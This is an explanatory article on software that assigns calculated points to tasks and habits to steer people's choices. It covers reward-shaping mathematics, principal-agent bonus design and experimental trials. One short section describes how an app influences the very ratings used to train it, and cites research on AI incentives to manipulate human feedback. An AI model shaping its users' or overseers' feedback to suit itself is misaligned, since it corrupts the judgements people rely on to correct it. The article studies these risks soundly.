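# AI systems that redesign human incentives to improve human choices

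## What it means for an AI to redesign a person's incentives

Some AI systems change people's incentives to try to improve their decisions. An incentive, broadly, is anything that makes an action more or less attractive to the person choosing, such as money, points, praise, or saved effort. The systems differ in what they change and whose interests they serve, but a to-do list can illustrate most of the basic ideas.

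*Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) describes software from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen that assigns points to the tasks on a to-do list. Suppose a doctoral student uses an app built on it. She has a thesis chapter to write and an inbox to clear, and most mornings she clears the inbox. She enters each goal with a deadline and a number for how much she values it, breaks it into tasks, and estimates how long each task will take. She also enters how many hours she plans to work today. The software returns a schedule for the day with points beside each task. An hour on the chapter might earn her 300 points and an hour of email 10, so she starts on the chapter.

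The points for a task depend on how much work its goal needs and how much time is left, as well as on the value the user gives that goal. Consul and colleagues worked through a case with three goals. The first was worth 1,000 and needed exactly the 12 units of time left before its deadline. The second was worth 500 and had plenty of time to spare. The third was worth 5,000, so someone looking only at the values might well have started with it, but it needed 505 units of time and had only 50. At the start, the highest-scoring tasks of the first goal earned about 1,574 points each and those of the second about 283. No task of the third earned more than 7, and several earned about minus 400, because nobody could finish that goal in time and the model gives almost no credit for partial completion. Stopping work scored about 10, so the best course was to stop once the first two goals were complete.

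### What the system can change

The app changes the reward for an action. Writing the chapter used to take effort and bring the student no immediate reward, but now it earns points. Other systems reward people with money or praise.

An AI can also change when and how it prompts a person. A reminder at nine in the morning, before the student has opened her email, might get her writing, while the same reminder at six in the evening might only annoy her. The AI can change the layout of her options too, such as which task is at the top of the list, which one opens by default, and how many taps it takes to reach the inbox. Prompts and layouts are both part of what behavioural scientists call choice architecture, the way a designer presents options, including their order, defaults, timing and wording.

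A prompt or a layout can change a person's incentives by changing how much effort each option takes. A task at the top of a list, for example, takes less effort to choose than one three screens down. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized choice architecture, concede in a footnote to *Nudge* (2008) that some of the interventions they recommend demand a little mental effort and "in that sense alter incentives".

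Advice and argument do not change the incentives. The student's supervisor can give her good reasons why the chapter matters more than the email, but the chapter is still unpleasant to start and the email is still easy. If she doubts the reasons, or accepts them but cannot bring herself to begin, she will probably spend the morning as before.

The line is not perfectly sharp, because points also carry information. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2020), an earlier account of the same software, presents the points as a way to communicate how valuable each task is in the long run. A student could treat the 300 points as advice and check it against her own view, but the method does not depend on her doing so. Its designers built it to work for someone who looks only at the next reward and never asks why the number is what it is, and an argument would not influence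 such a person.

Incentives also affect how people use advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experimental study of people making decisions with an AI adviser, attributed their overreliance on the AI at least partly to how such tasks reward them. Dynamic incentives reduced that overreliance and improved the joint performance of human and AI, while static incentives led participants to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. A company that wants its staff to think about an AI's recommendations may therefore have to change how it rewards that thinking, as well as improving the recommendations.

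### The person, the operator and the overseer

The student is the person whose incentives change. The operator is the company, employer or public body that deploys the AI and sets its objective. In her case, this might be her university, a software firm or, after she graduates, her employer. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, gave $519,423 towards the to-do list system and a companion app for building habits. In its summary of the grant, the agency noted that many organisations already use money, points, levels and badges to make employees more productive (National Science Foundation, 2019). Even if an employee and her employer agree that she procrastinates, they may disagree about what she should be doing instead.

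An overseer is anyone whose judgement helps to train, evaluate, approve or stop the AI. That may be an engineer who reviews the app's schedules before release, or the student herself. If she rates the day's plan in the app each evening, and the developers train the next version on those ratings, she is both user and overseer. The app influences what she does all day and perhaps how she feels about it by evening, so it influences the ratings used to train it.

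Researchers call a formal version of this arrangement "assistance". A human knows the goal, and the AI has to infer it from what the human does while also trying to achieve it. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* stresses that the human is part of the environment the AI acts on. The AI can therefore consider how its actions will affect what it learns about the goal.

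The loop can close without a rating form. *Computing Optimal Incentive Structures*, a project page from ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, lists personalised incentives among the Tübingen group's aims. These would be based on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Suppose the app offers 300 points for the chapter and the student writes it. Nobody can tell from that record alone whether she valued the chapter or the points, so a system that treats her behaviour as evidence of her goals could mistake the effect of its own incentives for her preferences.

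### The planning model behind the points

To set the points, the software needs a model of the student's situation. It uses a variant of the Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice in AI, which consists of states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards.

For a to-do list, a state is a record of which tasks she has finished. A list of twenty tasks has more than a million possible states. An action is whatever she can do next. In the model of Stojcheski and colleagues, that means any unfinished task or "slacking off", their name for dropping the work to do something enjoyable. They assume that she finishes every task she starts but cannot be sure how long it will take. Because people tend to underestimate how long tasks take, the software multiplies her time estimates by 1.39. The rewards count each unit of time spent working as a small loss and completing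 a goal as a gain equal to the value she gave it, reduced if she misses deadlines. According to a Scientific American report on the group's to-do tool, the calculation also includes how much the person dislikes each task.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. "Do whatever is quickest" is a policy, though usually a poor one. The value of a state is the total future reward that the student can expect from it if she takes the best actions from then on. A morning spent on the chapter may bring her no reward but still leave her in a state of higher value than the one she started in. Two hours of email would have felt better but left her in a state of about the same value as before.

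One reason people choose the email is present bias, which means giving immediate drawbacks and benefits more weight than one endorses on reflection. On Sunday the student wants to spend Monday morning on the chapter, but on Monday the effort looks larger than it did. Consul and colleagues cite this bias as a cause of procrastination. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, the cognitive scientists who proposed the method behind the software, describe a second cause in *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification* (2016). They explain that planning far ahead is hard because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps, so people fall back on shortcuts that stop planning early. A student with excellent self-control could still clear the inbox first because she hasn't worked out where the habit will leave her by the spring.

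Stojcheski and colleagues represent both causes with one simplified model, the myopic worker, who always takes the action with the best immediate reward, regardless of what comes later. Most people are less short-sighted than this. The remedy for such a worker is a pseudo-reward, which a designer adds to the rewards an action already brings. The student's points are pseudo-rewards. The software bases them on how much each task raises the value of her state, so that the best next step also brings the largest immediate reward. She no longer has to look ahead, because the software has already done so in calculating the points.

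### From hospital tokens to calculated points

Paying people in tokens to get them past a delay is an old technique. In the 1960s the psychologists Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin gave tokens to patients on a mental hospital ward for behaviour that helped them function there. In *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics*, Ayllon and Azrin (1965) wrote that the tokens bridged the delay between an act and its reward. In six experiments, patients kept up the behaviour while the scheme ran and did it considerably less when the researchers suspended it. Liberman's (2000) short history, *The Token Economy*, counts 110 such programmes across the United States and Western Europe at their height, with patients exchanging tokens for cigarettes, single rooms or visits home. Controlled studies found that the programmes worked, but they were not carried over when patients left the hospitals.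 Staff struggled to apply the rules consistently, managers disliked the cost, and the schemes were hard to run in open settings. Software removes much of that difficulty, since an app applies the same rule every time and works wherever people take their phones. It does not settle how many tokens an act should earn, and the older literature offers patchy guidance on that. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on reinforcement in autism and related conditions, cites a review of 96 published token-economy studies, of which only 18 described all the main parts of the procedure well enough for others to repeat it.

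Thaler and Sunstein (2008) took a different approach that left payments mostly unchanged. They defined a nudge as a change in choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or greatly changing economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it removes an option. Around the same time, software companies were borrowing points, levels and badges from video games. Deterding, Dixon and colleagues (2011) proposed a definition of this practice, called gamification, in *From game design elements to gamefulness*. Lieder and Griffiths complained in 2016 that nobody could predict when gamification would work or say how many points an action should earn. To address this, they applied to people the mathematics of reward shaping, a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards.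 Engineers had long used reward shaping to add pseudo-rewards that help a program find a good policy more easily, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* which additions leave the best policy unchanged.

### Better by whose standard?

Lieder and Griffiths meant their method to help people reach their own goals, but the underlying model doesn't require that. Eight years earlier, in *Value-based policy teaching with active indirect elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) used Markov decision processes to work out how an "interested party" can get the most value for itself by steering someone it can reward but not command. Their examples were a teacher with a student and a firm with a consumer. Zhang, Chen and Parkes later extended the problem to any limited change in a decision-maker's surroundings, in *A General Approach to Environment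 Design with One Agent*. A firm that wants more sales and a student who wants to finish a thesis could use very similar software, with different values entered at the start.

Layout can also help people or obstruct them. Thaler and Sunstein call design that obstructs people "sludge". UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but makes them call during limited hours to cancel.

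Even in the student's app, the standard is not entirely hers. She supplies the values of her goals, but the designers decided that productivity means the value a person generates in a fixed time. Stojcheski and colleagues also gave slacking off an arbitrary small positive value, leaving it to later work to find out how much people value their leisure. In the case with three goals, stopping scored about three points more than the best task of the hopeless goal, so a somewhat lower value for leisure would have favored working on something the user could never finish.

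Thaler and Sunstein's test is that a policy should make people better off "as judged by themselves". One of their imagined examples shows why this is hard to apply. The head of a school food service discovers that the order of the dishes changes what children eat. She cannot give the children what they would choose on their own, because their choice depends on the order, and the food has to go in some order. The student's case is similarly hard, because her judgement on Sunday differs from her judgement on Monday morning, and philosophers and economists dispute which should count. In an interview that the World Economic Forum (2021) published, Sunstein observed that more nudges now aim to protect third parties rather than the chooser. He gave the example of Swiss households being automatically enrolled in clean-energy programmes that they can leave.

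*Self++* (2026) proposes a framework for AI in extended reality (headsets and glasses that replace or add to what the wearer sees). The framework would build the user's standard into the design by requiring the system to label every nudge as its own, tie it to goals the user has stated, and let the user weaken it or switch it off. An operator could build the student's app that way. But an operator that earns more when she spends longer in the app would have a reason not to, and she might not notice the difference from the points alone. By whose standard is the chapter a better use of her morning than the inbox, and what keeps the system to that standard when someone else would gain from a different one?

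## How an algorithm calculates the points an action should earn

Even an app that serves only the student's own goals can lead her to make poor choices if it sets the points badly. Engineers first met this problem in machines. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a robot footballer that earns a bonus for touching the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

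In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell traced bugs like these to the form of the bonus and identified a form that cannot cause them.

### The shaping theorem

The designer starts by giving every state a number, called its potential and written Φ(s). An action that takes someone from state s to state s′ then earns the pseudo-reward

f = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. When γ is 1, a later reward counts as much as an immediate one, and the pseudo-reward is the change in potential. Moving to a state with a higher potential then earns points, and moving back loses the same number.

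According to the shaping theorem, adding pseudo-rewards of this form to a Markov decision process leaves its best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chose. To see why, take γ = 1 and add up the points of someone who passes through four states:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Adding up the points along a route cancels the potential of every state between the first and the last, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Everyone begins in the same state, so if the final state has a potential of zero, every route earns the same total, −Φ(s₀). Adding the same amount to every option cannot change which one is best.

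The argument also works when γ is below 1. After T steps the discounted points add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this requires the potentials to stay within some limit. Bahrpeyma also corrects a common misstatement by explaining that a single step in a loop may earn points, even though nobody can raise their total by going round.

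The same subtraction applies to every policy. A policy that was nearly the best therefore remains nearly the best, according to lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

### Points that a short-sighted person can follow

The theorem allows any potentials, including useless ones such as all zeros, which would earn nobody any points. Lieder and Griffiths wanted potentials that would help a myopic person, so they chose the value of each state, written V*(s).

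Their reasoning starts from what makes an action best. In any state, the best action is the one with the largest r + γV*(s′), its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. (If chance affects the next state, the model takes the average.) A myopic person compares only the immediate rewards, r. If the designer sets Φ = V*, the immediate reward she sees becomes

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

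The last term is the same for every action she can take, because she starts in state s whichever she picks. The action with the largest immediate reward is now also the best action in the long run.

A simplified version of the student's morning, with γ set to 1, shows the calculation. She can write a draft, which has a reward of −3 because of the effort, or watch television, which has a reward of 1 and ends the day. Once she has a draft, she can revise it or watch television, again for a reward of 1. Revising takes effort worth −2 but finishes the chapter, which is worth 10, so it has a net reward of 8 and ends the day.

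The software works backwards from the end of the day. That state has a value of 0 because nothing more can happen. Once she has a draft, the best she can do is revise it, so that state has a value of 8. At the start, writing and then revising brings −3 + 8 = 5, which is more than television brings, so the starting state has a value of 5.

Without points, writing is worth −3 and television 1, so a myopic student watches television. The software adds 8 − 5 = 3 points for writing and 0 − 5 = −5 for television, which brings the totals to 0 and −4. Once she has a draft, revising is worth 8 − 8 = 0 and television 1 − 8 = −7. She chooses the larger number each time, so she writes and then revises. If she deletes the draft, she loses the 3 points she earned by writing it.

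The points come to −5 whatever she does:

| What she does | Her own rewards | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes, then revises | −3 + 8 = 5 | 3 − 8 = −5 | 0 |
| Watches television at once | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Writes, then watches television | −3 + 1 = −2 | 3 − 8 = −5 | −7 |
| Writes, deletes, rewrites, revises | −3 + 0 − 3 + 8 = 2 | 3 − 3 + 3 − 8 = −5 | −3 |

This depends on the final state having a potential of zero. The designer could instead treat a day that ended in television as a separate final state with a potential of 6. Watching television immediately would then total 1 + 6 − 5 = 2, compared with 0 for finishing the chapter, so the best policy would change.

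Lieder and Griffiths built the same calculation into a planning game in which players flew a plane between six cities. In one city, the best route required a flight that lost 70 points instead of one that lost 30. Adding the calculated points changed these values to +2 and −12. The better flight showed +2 in every city, so players needed to look only one step ahead instead of four.

V* can rarely be calculated exactly for real problems, so Lieder and Griffiths also tried a rough estimate based on how far each city was from the most profitable one. The best route did not change, as the theorem requires, but finding it meant looking two or three steps ahead. A poor potential can be worse than none while someone is still learning. Parr notes that it can slow a learning program and waste its exploration, although it does not change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that how much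 shaping helps such a program depends partly on the program's initial estimates, and that shifting the potentials can increase the benefit.

### What a flat bonus gets wrong

Most point systems are simpler than this. Suppose the app awards 5 points for each draft and deducts none for deleting one. Writing a draft is now worth −3 + 5 = 2, so the student can write, delete and write again, gaining 2 each time. With no deadline and no discounting, the best policy is to repeat this forever and never finish the chapter.

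The flat bonus works for the myopic student. At the start she compares 2 for writing with 1 for television, and she writes. With a draft she compares 8 for revising with 1 for television and nothing for deleting, and she revises. The loop attracts only someone who can see that deleting the draft will let her earn the bonus again. Real people fall somewhere between these two extremes. They might discover such a loop by accident and learn to repeat it, as some players did in one version of the planning game.

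Lieder and Griffiths state that pseudo-rewards retain the best policy of any decision process "if and only if" they have the potential-based form. "Only if" means that for any bonus of another form, there is some decision process in which it changes the best policy. The same bonus may be harmless in other processes. If the app had no way to delete a draft, for example, the flat 5 points would be harmless. Writing and revising would total 10 and television 1, so the best policy would be the same as before. Adding a delete button makes the bonus harmful. A designer may be able to use such a bonus safely if they know the process in detail, but otherwise they can rely only on the potential-based form.

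Researchers have used this gap to find other safe bonuses. In one method that Bahrpeyma reviews, the designer can award almost any bonus as long as the system takes all of it back by the end of the episode and bases each deduction only on bonuses it has already given. The app could give 5 points for every draft and take them back at the end of the day. Writing ten drafts would then leave the student with no more points than writing one.

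### Can people game the calculated points?

The method's designers have claimed that people cannot game points of this kind. This holds if the model matches the person's situation, because every sequence of actions in the model earns the same total number of points. Nobody can then gain by collecting points at the expense of the goal.

Suppose finishing the chapter is worth only 2 to the student, perhaps because her supervisor has told her that the thesis will not need it. Revising really nets her 0, but the app still counts it as 10 and awards the same points as before. She does best by watching television at once, which is worth 1. If she writes and then gives up, she ends with −2, and if she finishes, she ends with −3.

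A far-sighted student still chooses correctly. The points lower every route's total by 5, so she compares −4 for television with −7 for giving up partway and −8 for finishing. The error in the app's values doesn't harm her, because the theorem holds for any potentials, including mistaken ones.

The myopic student does worse. At the start she sees 0 for writing and −4 for television, so she writes. Revising then brings 0 − 8 = −8 and television −7, so she gives up and ends with −2. Without the app, she would have watched television and ended with 1. The guarantee therefore protects people who plan ahead much more than the people the method was meant to help. For them, the benefit depends on an accurate model.

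This pattern is well known in theories of procrastination. *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* (2023) describes an agent who judges a task worth completing, pays for a membership it requires, and then abandons the task. The cause in that example is the agent's own bias rather than a misleading first step supplied by an app. The paper proposes dividing a step into smaller pieces, which lowers the agent's bias towards that step. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies how a teacher or platform could change the network of tasks so that a biased person completes the important ones on the way to the goal.

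Updating an app's estimates can also let people keep points they should lose. Suppose a student has earned 3 points for her draft, and the app then lowers its estimate of what finishing is worth from 10 to 5. The draft's value falls from 8 to 3, and the value of the start falls from 5 to 1. If the app switches to the new values, she loses only 2 points for deleting the draft and keeps 1 for work she has thrown away. Bahrpeyma describes the solution, which Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012. When someone leaves a state, the system must subtract the same potential that it credited on arrival. The potentials then cancel in the sum as before, even though they have changed.

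The model does not account for false reports. The student could tick off the draft without writing it and still collect the 3 points. The theorem compares only the actions in the decision process, and ticking the box without doing the work is not one of them. A designer could add that action to the model, but the software would still need some way to tell a real draft from a false report.

### From the example to a real to-do list

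The student's morning has three states, but a list of n tasks has 2ⁿ. Stojcheski and colleagues reduced that number by splitting the problem into two levels. One level tracks which goals she has completed, and the other tracks the tasks within a single goal. If a list of twenty tasks consists of five goals with four tasks each, its roughly one million states shrink to 32 for the goals and 16 for the tasks within each goal, or 112 in all.

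The software also reduces computation within each goal. If none of the goal's tasks has a deadline, every order of doing them has the same total value, so the software evaluates just one. If some tasks have deadlines, it takes the one with the earliest deadline first. In one comparison, a standard method needed about 193 seconds for a list of 16 tasks, while the software handled 800 tasks in about 191 seconds.

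The price is that the software plans to finish one goal before it starts another. Stojcheski and colleagues give a case in which this fails:

| Task | Time needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, first task | 1 | 1 |
| Goal 1, second task | 3 | 6 |
| Goal 2, first task | 2 | 3 |
| Goal 2, second task | 4 | 10 |

Someone who alternates between the goals finishes the tasks at times 1, 3, 6 and 10 and meets every deadline. Someone who completes goal 1 first finishes the first task of goal 2 at time 6, three units late. The authors expect such losses to be small in practice because the software recalculates after each completed task, but they left the question to later work.

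To penalise missed deadlines, the software divides a goal's value by 1 + β, where β grows with the total delay, so a goal worth 1,000 falls to 500 when β reaches 1. It also multiplies time estimates by 1.39, a factor taken from a 1967 study of project planning by William King and Talmadge Wilson. If the student enters three hours for a set of exercises, the app shows her about four hours and eleven minutes. In principle the model treats the duration as random, with possible values spread around the corrected estimate, but this was too slow in practice. With only two possible durations per task, the online version could support no more than six goals of ten tasks each, while with one it handled five goals of 150 tasks each.

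#### The last step

An app that displayed only the pseudo-rewards would take 8 points away from the student just as she completed her goal. The pseudo-reward for revising is 0 − 8 = −8, because the state before she revises already includes the finished chapter's value of 8, and no further reward remains afterwards.

Stojcheski and colleagues solved this by adding a state after the last task, in which all the work is done but the reward has yet to arrive. In the example, that state is worth 10, so revising earns 10 − 8 = 2 points, which exactly offsets its effort. An automatic step that takes no time then delivers the reward of 10 and removes 10 points. The student never chooses that step, so the deduction doesn't discourage her.

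#### The number on the screen

The software converts each task's pseudo-reward into the points shown on the screen. It multiplies the pseudo-reward by 1.1, adds the task's expected immediate reward in the model, which is usually negative, and then adds a constant. Without the factor of 1.1, the best tasks would tie, as writing and revising do in the example, where both come to 0. The extra 0.1 favours tasks that take more effort. The constant makes the points for the whole list add up to the total value of the goals. On a sample student's list, the four tasks for the day earned 686, 684, 683 and 619 points.

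Adding a constant b to every pseudo-reward doesn't change the ranking of the tasks on the screen. Lieder and Griffiths showed that it is the same as shifting every potential by b/(1 − γ). But that expression is undefined when γ is 1, and then the constant can matter because some routes contain more actions than others. If the app took an extra 5 points from every action in the student's morning, television would total −9 and writing and revising together −10, so a student who planned ahead would watch television.

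Including the model's expected reward in the displayed points carries a further risk, because planning ahead then no longer protects a person from the software's mistakes about her rewards. Stojcheski and colleagues argue that including the expected reward is safe because it doubles the person's rewards, which leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, she feels the effort of a task herself and also sees it counted in the points. But the points double her rewards only if the software has them right. For the student who values finishing at 2, the actual rewards are 1 for television and −3 for finishing the chapter, while the software assumes 1 and 5. Both options then add up to 2, and the pseudo-rewards subtract the same amount from each, so even a far-sighted student has no reason to prefer television, although it is clearly better for her. If finishing were worth 3 to her, she would write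 and revise the chapter even though her own rewards for doing so add up to −2.

Consul and colleagues found that this version also set the wrong points when the user could not finish everything on time, because it assumed that she could. Their replacement lets her mark which sub-goals are essential to a goal, and it handles tasks that she values for their own sake. It solves the top level of the list first and passes the resulting values down, level by level, until every task has its points. In their tests, it performed as well as an exact calculation on a set of small cases, and it could handle a list of nine goals and 576 tasks.

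### Points for building a habit

Lieder and colleagues (2024), in *Gamification of Behavior Change*, applied the method to habits, which require repeating the same action, unlike a to-do list, which ends when the tasks are done. Their chatbot encourages people to drink water at a chosen moment each day.

The state is now a single number, the strength of the habit, s, which runs from 0 to 1. It rises to s + α(1 − s) each time the person does the action and falls to s(1 − α) each time she misses it. The chatbot uses α = 0.1, so a success closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1 and a miss removes a tenth of the current strength. The habit counts as formed when s passes a threshold, θ, of 0.9. Someone who starts from 0 and never misses needs 22 repetitions.

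Doing the action takes 1 − s units of effort, where s is the strength of the habit, while skipping it takes none. The action therefore gets easier as the habit grows. The person receives a reward when the habit's strength crosses the threshold. If she is going to build the habit anyway, doing the action today reduces the effort still ahead of her by 1 − s. This raises the value of her state by 1 − s, so she earns a pseudo-reward equal to the effort she has just made. When she misses a day, the pseudo-reward is V*(s(1 − α)) − V*(s), a loss that reflects the extra effort she will now need.

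The chatbot turns these values into points by multiplying them by a maximum, M = 13, and rounding to the nearest whole number. To set the starting strength, it asks how often the person did the action in the previous week, so someone who drank her water on two days out of seven starts at 2/7. If she drinks it on the first day, she earns 13 × 5/7, which rounds to 9 points, and her strength rises to about 0.36. If she doesn't, she loses 4 points and her strength falls to about 0.26. As the habit grows, she earns less for each success and loses more for each failure.

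These formulas are easy to put into an app, but they make strong assumptions about the person. The chatbot uses the same learning rate for everyone. If a habit forms more slowly than α = 0.1 implies, the points will fade while the action is still hard, which is when she needs them most. The chatbot also relies on her to report whether she drank the water. As with the to-do list, a designer can use the calculation to find how many points an action deserves if the model is right and the report is true.

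### When the points serve someone else

So far, the designer has wanted to leave the person's best policy unchanged, but a company may want to change it. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study a "principal" who adds bonuses to an "agent's" rewards to get more of what the principal wants. Their example is a navigation app such as Waze, which might use coupons or game elements to draw drivers past places that have paid for advertising.

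The principal has a fixed budget. It can add bonuses to any actions, but it cannot impose penalties, and the bonuses it offers must not add up to more than the budget. The agent then picks whichever policy gives the largest total of his own rewards and the bonuses. In a small example the agent can choose among several routes, and the budget is 1:

| Route | Agent's own reward | Principal's reward |
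|---|---|---|
| Agent's favourite | 8 | 2 |
| Compromise | 7 | 3.5 |
| Principal's favourite | 6 | 5 |

The principal would need a bonus of 2 to make its own favourite as attractive as the agent's, which exceeds its budget. It puts the whole budget on the compromise instead, which now brings the agent 8, as much as his favourite. The model assumes that he settles ties in the principal's favour, so he switches to the compromise.

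With many possible actions, the principal has to decide which changes in behaviour to reward. That makes the problem NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Ben-Porat and colleagues found fast approximations for problems in which each state can be reached from only one other, and for problems in which the outcome of every action is certain and the process ends after a fixed number of steps.

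Their algorithm for the first kind is based on the observation that a principal that spends its budget efficiently gives the agent just enough to make up for what he loses by switching. In the example, switching lowers the agent's total under his original rewards from 8 to 7, and the bonus of 1 brings it back to 8.

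## Trials of calculated points: planning games, to-do lists and habits

To test whether points improve people's choices, researchers need to know which choices are better. That is hard to establish when, for example, a student is choosing between working on a thesis and answering email. Most trials of calculated points have therefore used tasks in which the experimenters set the goal and paid people for reaching it, so they could score every choice objectively. The results are weaker evidence about whether points help people with goals they choose for themselves.

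The method's designers ran four such experiments between 2016 and 2019. The participants were adults in the United States who worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

### The flight game

Two of the experiments used the game in which players fly a plane between six cities. In January 2016, the researchers recruited 200 people to play 24 rounds each. Every round began in a random city and had a one-in-six chance of ending after each flight. Players received 50 cents plus a bonus of up to $2, based on how well they did compared with others in their group.

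The groups saw different payoffs for the same flights. One saw the real payoffs, and another saw payoffs that included the calculated points. For a third group, the researchers based the points on a rough estimate of each city's value. The last group's points followed a rule that a designer might choose by intuition, with 50 points for any flight that brought the plane closer to the most profitable city and no deduction for flying away from it. The researchers scored all players by the real payoffs.

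The median player without help lost 18.75 points per round, while the median player with the calculated points gained 5.00. Points based on the rough estimate also helped, but less. The intuitive points brought no significant benefit. They made a bad shortcut to the most profitable city look better than the best route, so even a player who planned perfectly would have chosen wrongly.

This confirms that the calculation works on people when the model is exactly right. It shows less about intuitive bonuses in general, because the researchers tested only one, 50 points, which they acknowledge was slightly too high for this game. A smaller bonus might have done better. The players also didn't know that anyone had added points. They saw one number for each flight and tended to choose the larger, so the experiment could not show whether people care about points as such.

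The next experiment, in March 2016, did show players the points. The researchers divided the payoffs by ten, expressed them in dollars, and showed the points as stars. Stars had no cash value, but they raised a player's rank as a pilot. After exclusions, mostly of people who had played before, 316 players remained.

| What players saw | Median result per round |
|---|---|
| Real payoffs only | −$0.73 |
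| Real payoffs, with the points shown separately as stars | −$0.50 |
| Real payoffs, with stars for payoff and points combined | +$0.17 |
| Payoffs changed to include the points | +$0.42 |

Separate stars did not help significantly. Players had to add two numbers for every possible flight, which the researchers suspected was tedious and led to mistakes. Combined stars worked about as well as changing the payoffs themselves. This is a practical reason for the to-do-list software to add a task's expected reward to its points before displaying them, although doing so also exposes people to the software's mistakes about their rewards.

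The experiment cannot show whether the combined stars worked as advice, as an incentive, or as both. The researchers told players in that group that they could earn the most by always taking the flight with more stars, so a player who wanted the cash bonus but had no interest in stars would still have had good reason to follow them.

People who get used to points might also plan worse when the points are removed. In a preliminary follow-up, this did not seem to happen when players stayed in the same game, but the researchers had not yet tested whether it happens when people move to a different task.

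### Essays for pay

The other two experiments used a to-do list. In April 2017, the researchers offered people $20 for completing five writing assignments within ten days. Anyone who finished fewer would receive $3 for each hour's worth of completed work. Of the 120 people who signed up, 111 created an account on the study's website, where they could write the essays in any order and at any time.

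One group had a plain list, and another earned the same number of points for every essay. Two more groups earned calculated points, which were higher for the essays that people found harder. The website showed these as points to one group and as virtual dollars to the other.

| Group | People | Completed all five essays |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 29 | 58.6% |
| Equal points | 28 | 53.6% |
| Calculated points | 28 | 78.6% |
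| Calculated points shown as dollars | 26 | 92.3% |

With the groups combined in pairs, calculated points raised completion from 56.1% (32 of 57 people) to 85.2% (46 of 54). This is a large effect, but the combined figure includes the group that saw dollars. Some of them may have responded more strongly to dollars than they would have to points, although the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant.

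Almost all of the benefit came from getting people started. Of the participants with calculated points, 87% completed a first essay, compared with 60% of those without. About 95% of those who completed one went on to complete all five, whether or not they had calculated points.

The reason the points had this effect is unclear. One explanation quoted in Scientific American is that they give people nearby, attainable goals and show them their progress. But equal points do that too, and they did not help. Perhaps a large number of points made a daunting essay more attractive to start, or perhaps people took the differences between the numbers as a sign that someone had thought carefully about the tasks.

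Participants needed all five essays to earn the bonus, so they didn't have to decide which were worth writing. The last experiment, in February 2019, tested that decision. Participants had a week and a list of ten essays, five in each of two projects. Each project took roughly an hour and a half, but one paid $20 and the other $1. The researchers compared three versions of the list, one plain, one with calculated points, and one with simpler points based only on the length of each task. The calculated points were negative for every essay in the $1 project, while the simpler scheme gave both projects about the same number of points.

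| | Plain list | Points by length | Calculated points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on the $1 project | 32.6% | 41.9% | 11.1% |
| Average number of its essays completed | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.38 |
| Completed the $20 project | 34.9% | 37.2% | 42.2% |

The calculated points kept people away from the poor project. About a third of those with a plain list worked on it, even though the researchers had told everyone what each project paid. However, comparing the points with a scheme that ignores pay is a weak test. Simply dividing each project's pay by its length would also have ranked the two projects correctly. The experiment therefore shows that points should reflect the value of the goal, but not that anyone needs a planning algorithm to calculate them.

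The differences in completing the $20 project were not statistically significant. The researchers think the longer list discouraged so many people that the experiment could not detect an effect. With about 44 people in each group, the results are compatible with either a substantial benefit or none. Avoiding a bad project saved people time, but there is no good evidence that they spent it on the better one.

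### Did people feel manipulated?

In an exit survey, participants in the two-project experiment rated how free they felt to choose their tasks (autonomy) and how much they felt the website had manipulated them (intrusion). The median autonomy rating was 6.2 with calculated points, 5.1 with the plain list and 4.9 with points by length. The median intrusion ratings were 0.50, 1.75 and 1.50, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant.

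The ratings are encouraging, but judging from the reported statistics, only 49 participants answered these questions, including 19 with calculated points and 12 with a plain list. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate loss of autonomy. People who disliked the website may also have been less likely to return for the survey.

The ratings are also hard to apply to other settings. These participants had volunteered for paid work, could leave at any time, and saw points that directed them towards a $20 bonus they presumably wanted. An employee whose manager sets the values has less reason to feel that the points serve her interests. The same survey found significantly higher motivation with calculated points than with a plain list, but in the same small sample.

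### Learning a better way to do a task

Points might also help people put up with being bad at something new. Xu, Wirzberger and Lieder (2019), in *How should we incentivize learning?*, tested this with a spaceship game of about six minutes. Players could move the ship across a grid one square at a time or search for the one letter key that would send it straight to its destination. Each move or failed guess lost them a point, and each arrival earned 20. Because the game lasted many rounds, always searching for the key would have earned 154 points on average, compared with 8 for never searching.

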